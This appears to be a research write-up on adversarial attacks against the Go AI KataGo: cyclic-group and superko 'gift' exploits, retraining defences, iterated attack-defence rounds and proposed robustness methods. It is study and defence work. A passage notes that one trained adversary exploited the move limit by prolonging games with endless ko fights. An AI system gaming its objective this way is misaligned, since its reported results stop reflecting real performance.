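However, the results of Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play isn't necessary either. Their convolutional network learned only from human games and still misjudged rings badly. Large rings hardly ever appear in human games or in self-play.

KataGo's later training also suggests that the networks misjudge cyclic groups because they rarely encounter them. Since December 2022, a fraction of a percent of KataGo's self-play games have started with a ring on the board. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in how the networks evaluated many such positions. These were still self-play games, so a network can learn about rings by playing itself if rings come up often enough. Self-play may still contribute to the problem indirectly, because two copies of one network are unlikely to create these positions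 on their own.

To separate the effect of self-play from that of rarity, researchers could train one network by self-play and an identical one against a varied population of opponents, with rings equally common in both sets of games. If the second network judged rings better, training only by self-play would be part of the problem. If both did equally well, the rarity of rings would be enough to explain the misjudgments. They could then train a new adversary against each network, because good scores on a fixed set of rings might not carry over to new ones.

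### No complete list of rings

A network's training on one kind of ring often doesn't carry over to another. Tseng and colleagues found this when they trained KataGo to resist one adversary after another, and each new adversary searched for a ring that still worked. One put a small living group inside the ring and let the victim have an eye. The next made the inner group very large. Later ones marked out their own territory and let the victim invade it, which cut off the inner group and closed the ring. Others added one to three kos, or reduced the inner group to a small diamond of stones. All of these were about equally easy for a human player to defend against.

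The attacks also depend on board size. Some adversaries begin to win with their characteristic attacks on 11×11 boards, while the one that uses bamboo joints needs at least 15×15. A program that passes a test on small boards could therefore still be vulnerable on the standard 19×19 board.

Rotations and reflections are much easier to handle because a programmer can list all eight orientations of the board and train on them or build them into the network. What the network learned about one ring would then apply to all eight versions of it, but not to a ring of a different shape.

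Rings have no such list, and even a rough classification gives 36 kinds. The ring can have no eye, a small eye or a large one; the group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled; the ring's connections can be solid or loose; and the ring may or may not be racing another group for liberties. This classification leaves out the ring's size, its place on the board, the liberties of each group and any kos. No rotation or reflection turns one of these kinds into another, so the network has to learn from examples what they have in common.

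## Which defences have been tried, and did they hold?

Retraining has made KataGo almost immune to attacks it has trained against, but not to new ones. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, when KataGo had been training on cyclic positions for almost a year and a half. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and some of the new adversaries failed against deep search, so the same methods might work better at a larger scale.

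### What a defence has to withstand

Testing a defence requires training a new adversary against the defended program, because attackers can adapt. The passing defence described earlier stopped the pass adversary completely, but the same training method then produced the cyclic attack.

Tseng and colleagues judge defended programs by three standards. The first is that the program must not lose through blunders that a person would avoid. In this test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game may hand a few of the program's decisions to an ordinary skilled player. The program fails if that player, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer chooses the moment because a person can't be expected to foresee where the program will go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck, such as a beginner's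 capturing of stones that are already dead, which sometimes saves a cyclic group.

The second standard is the cost of training an attacker. For a program π and a tolerated win rate p, it is

R_p(π) = min C(σ),

where C(σ) is the computation needed to train an adversary σ. The minimum runs over all adversaries that win at least a share 1 − p of their games against π without using more computation per move than π does. Nobody can calculate this minimum, but every successful adversary sets an upper limit on it. For p = 0.5, the limit is at most the cost of training π itself, since a second copy of π would win half the games. An attacker who could read the weights would get that copy for nothing, so the standard is only useful if attackers can query the network but not copy it.

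The third standard is efficient use of extra search, which the discussion of deeper search has already covered.

### Training on attack positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's main training run began using hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo plays both sides from there, and its value head learns from the results which rings of stones survive. The share grew as Go players online found other kinds of rings. In February 2023, Wu put it at a few tenths of a percent in a comment on the LessWrong post about Pelrine's wins, then titled *Go has been un-solved*.

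Only a small share of KataGo's training uses ring positions because its developers also want to preserve its strength in normal games. In late 2023, about 14% of self-play games started from custom positions, and rings were a minor part of those.

Retraining KataGo was enough to stop the original adversary. Wang and colleagues found that this adversary won 0 of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) at one visit. They then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. The updated adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. It still won by capturing cyclic groups, though in a slightly different way.

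Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks. For the December 2023 network, they trained the "continuous adversary", which kept switching to KataGo's newest network as its opponent during training. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the "big adversary", which beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, oblong ring.

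All the adversaries below play with 600 visits. Their training cost includes that of any earlier adversary they started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before the defence | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
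| December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The original adversary's cost is 10% here and was 14% earlier because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.)

At 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35% of games and the continuous adversary won 27% against the same December 2023 network. The big adversary is therefore better at high visit counts, so the rise in win rates since May 2023 isn't evidence that KataGo became easier to beat.

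The small amount of computation needed to adapt the attack is more discouraging for the defence. The continuous adversary needed 1,098 days of additional training, and the big adversary needed only 293, or 0.7% of the computation used to train its victim. Both started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary improved slowly because its curriculum was long and it settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. The big adversary was still improving when they stopped its training to save computation.

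### The gift attack

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a cyclic group. It won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, although the network is probably superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attack gets KataGo to give away two stones it can't win back. In a simplified version, KataGo plays White and has a stone on the middle of three points in a row. Black's stones enclose the left and middle points on their other sides, and White's stones enclose the right point.

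| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position, White to move | empty | white | empty |
| White plays left, offering two stones | white | white | empty |
| Black plays right and captures both | empty | empty | black |
| White wants to play middle and capture one | empty | white | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, and nothing else on the board has changed, so the superko rule in Tromp-Taylor forbids White from recapturing. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that this ban brings one of its own dead groups back to life. White could have avoided this by playing on the right at the start, which connects the middle stone to its other stones.

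The mistake is odd because KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids, and the gift wouldn't have helped even if KataGo could recapture. Wu discussed possible reasons in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of this work. Another version of superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is also to move, and it would allow White's recapture here. Yet Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions are the same under both versions. The two versions almost never lead to different results. The same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from those games.

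The gift trap takes only two or three moves, fewer than most cyclic traps, so search finds it more easily, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. After KataGo trained on positions from these games, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. It had also won no games against the June 2022 network, even at 4 visits. This was probably because it had specialized in one victim, since Wu found that older networks also misevaluate the gift positions.

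At one stage of training, this adversary prolonged 59% of its games with endless ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. Counting such games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and a penalty worse than any normal loss ended the behaviour. When training fails to produce an attack, the reason may therefore be a problem with the training rather than a strong defence.

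### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few attack positions and relied on people to choose them. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method that needs no expert. They started with the June 2022 network as the victim and the original adversary, then trained the two in turn, each against the latest version of the other, for nine rounds.

During its turns of training, the victim played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. About 90% of the move data still came from self-play, because a self-play game supplies moves from both sides while a game against the adversary supplies them from only one. In preliminary tests, a much larger share of adversary games often weakened the victim's ordinary play, and a smaller share slowed its learning.

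The costs are in days on one V100.

| Round | Training the victim | Training the adversary | Most victim visits during the adversary's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

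The victims learned quickly. With 16 or more visits, each one usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, and with 256 visits it soon won more than 95% of games, partly because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the victims rarely won every game, even though their opponents played very badly by normal standards, and they remained vulnerable when they searched very little.

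The adversaries took 18 times as much computation as the victims, which limited the whole experiment. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary improved slowly and finished with a low win rate. The next victim then had only a weak attack to learn from, and the researchers doubt that it learned much. The ninth adversary beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits, so the low win rates in those earlier rounds probably came from adversaries getting stuck rather than from a successful defence.

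The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against that network. The two defended programs shared some weaknesses even though they had learned from different examples.

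The defence also weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the network it started from. The researchers estimate that it was 107 Elo points weaker, though still far stronger than any human.

### A new attack on the final victim

The ninth adversary had learned from all the previous rounds, which a real attacker would not have access to. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against only the final victim. They started from an early version of the original adversary, which could beat undefended KataGo without search but had not yet discovered cyclic groups.

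The adversary still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training, including that of the early version, took 1,401 V100 GPU-days. This was just under 5% of the computation used to train the victim, including the eight rounds of adversaries.

The attack relies on bamboo joints, the loose connections described earlier. In an example game on *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the victim forms its first such joint by move 24, and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring, then threatens to cut through one of the joints. The victim connects there, filling the ring's last liberty, and loses the entire ring on the next move. It could instead have captured one of the many black stones in atari.

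Deep search largely stopped this attack. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 4% of games, and more training no longer helped it. Another adversary, trained starting from the finished original, showed the same pattern, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

With only 64 visits of their own, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against victims using 512 visits, so the wins at that setting did not depend on the adversary's slightly larger search of 600 visits. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

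It is harder to say whether the final victim is safe from new attackers at high visit counts. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence of safety. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so a strong attack does exist.

### People against the retrained programs

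Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and then tried their attacks on the December 2023 network without a computer's help.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous adversary's | 512 | won once, after more than 20 attempts |
| Big adversary's | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| Gift | 1 | won |
| Gift | 256 and 512 | failed in several attempts |

His 14 wins in 15 games against the KGS bot, before this retraining had much effect, suggest that the defence made the attack harder for people as well. But the difficulty depended on the kind of ring. The continuous adversary's attack requires a combination of several precise shapes, and even careful copies of them often failed. In the game he won, the final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have kept KataGo from looking at what would follow. KataGo made the same mistake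 in that position when it searched with 4,096 visits. The main difficulty with the big adversary's attack was making the inner group large without letting KataGo invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

The gift attack is hard to copy because KataGo has to search the relevant part of the board enough to offer the stones, but not enough to see what happens next. An opponent must therefore keep moves elsewhere almost equally attractive, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary balances this much more precisely than a person can. A cyclic attack, by contrast, works better the less KataGo searches around the ring.

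### Did the defences fail?

The defended programs failed by the standard of avoidable blunders, since an amateur can defend against all these attacks almost every time. They also failed the search standard against the strongest adversaries, although they passed it against the gift adversary and the one that uses bamboo joints.

The defences did more to increase the compute needed for an attack. By Wang and colleagues' figures, the original adversary reached a 65% win rate against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits after about 750 V100 GPU-days of training. The continuous adversary needed 4,476 in total to reach the same rate against the December 2023 network, about six times as many. The comparison is rough because neither figure is the minimum compute required, and the big adversary, with less training, did better against a later network. The increase also hinders only attackers who start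 from scratch. The researchers have released their code, and anyone who can start from an existing adversary needs only enough compute to adapt it.

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. All nine rounds of victim training together used only 1.3% as much compute as training the original network.

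Learning to handle one kind of ring helped little with the next. If each new kind needs its own examples, the defender has to find nearly all of them, while the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. The nine rounds give no clear sign that attackers were running out of new kinds. The ninth adversary took four times as long to train as the first, but the researchers stopped each round under different conditions, so this doesn't establish a trend. More training on attack positions would probably keep making attacks harder, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to remove the weakness unless the network also starts to generalize from one kind of ring to another.

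### Other proposed defences

Finding attacks was the bottleneck, so one proposal is to find them faster through latent adversarial training. The trainer disturbs the network's internal values directly and teaches it to play well anyway, without first finding a game that causes the disturbance. This could save much of the adversary's training time, but the disturbances may not resemble anything an opponent can cause with legal moves.

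Both research teams also suggest training against a population of opponents. In a method called policy-space response oracles, the trainer keeps a collection of strategies, computes a mixture that is hard to exploit, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the collection. The nine rounds were a simple version of this, except that every adversary descended from the previous one, which may explain why all the adversaries used rings. A more varied population might find other weaknesses, but it would take more computation.

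Other methods aim for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts a strategy according to how much better the alternatives would have done, has beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to games with very many positions. DeepNash, a related approach by DeepMind, has worked in Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. But success at that scale doesn't guarantee safety from a trained adversary. In the small poker game discussed earlier, a rough approximation of perfect play was still highly exploitable.

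The victim could also keep learning while under attack. A bot that learned from its defeats might not have kept losing to Pelrine in the same way. KataGo's regular updates already do this slowly, and they defeated the continuous adversary within months. But an attacker can download a network, train against that frozen copy and then play the updated program before it has trained on the new attack. This defence works better for a program that only its owner can run, since the owner can watch for anyone practising against it.

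Neither team tested these proposals on Go.

### Where KataGo stands in late 2026

KataGo has changed substantially since the attacks of 2024. According to the update notes on its training site, KataGo added a larger type of convolutional network in May 2024, and a still larger one from outside contributors began generating self-play games in April 2026. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, added the first official support for transformers, and the main run began switching its self-play to them on 25 August. On 15 September, the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

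The notes don't mention cyclic groups, or whether the new networks still train on positions that contain them. The new design is unlikely to be a sufficient defence, since Tseng and colleagues' own transformer had the same weakness. But that program was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on attack positions, so its losses don't show how the new networks would do.

The site's strength ratings can't settle this either, because they come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, none of which uses the strategy of luring its opponent into forming a ring. A network could therefore rise in these ratings without getting better at defending a ring.

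Testing the current networks would require training another adversary. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger networks of May 2024 because their attack software used an older version of KataGo, and updating it would have taken some engineering work. Testing the transformers would require that work too, before the adversary could be trained. The three cyclic adversaries adapted to KataGo's retrained networks each took between 293 and 1,155 V100 days to train.
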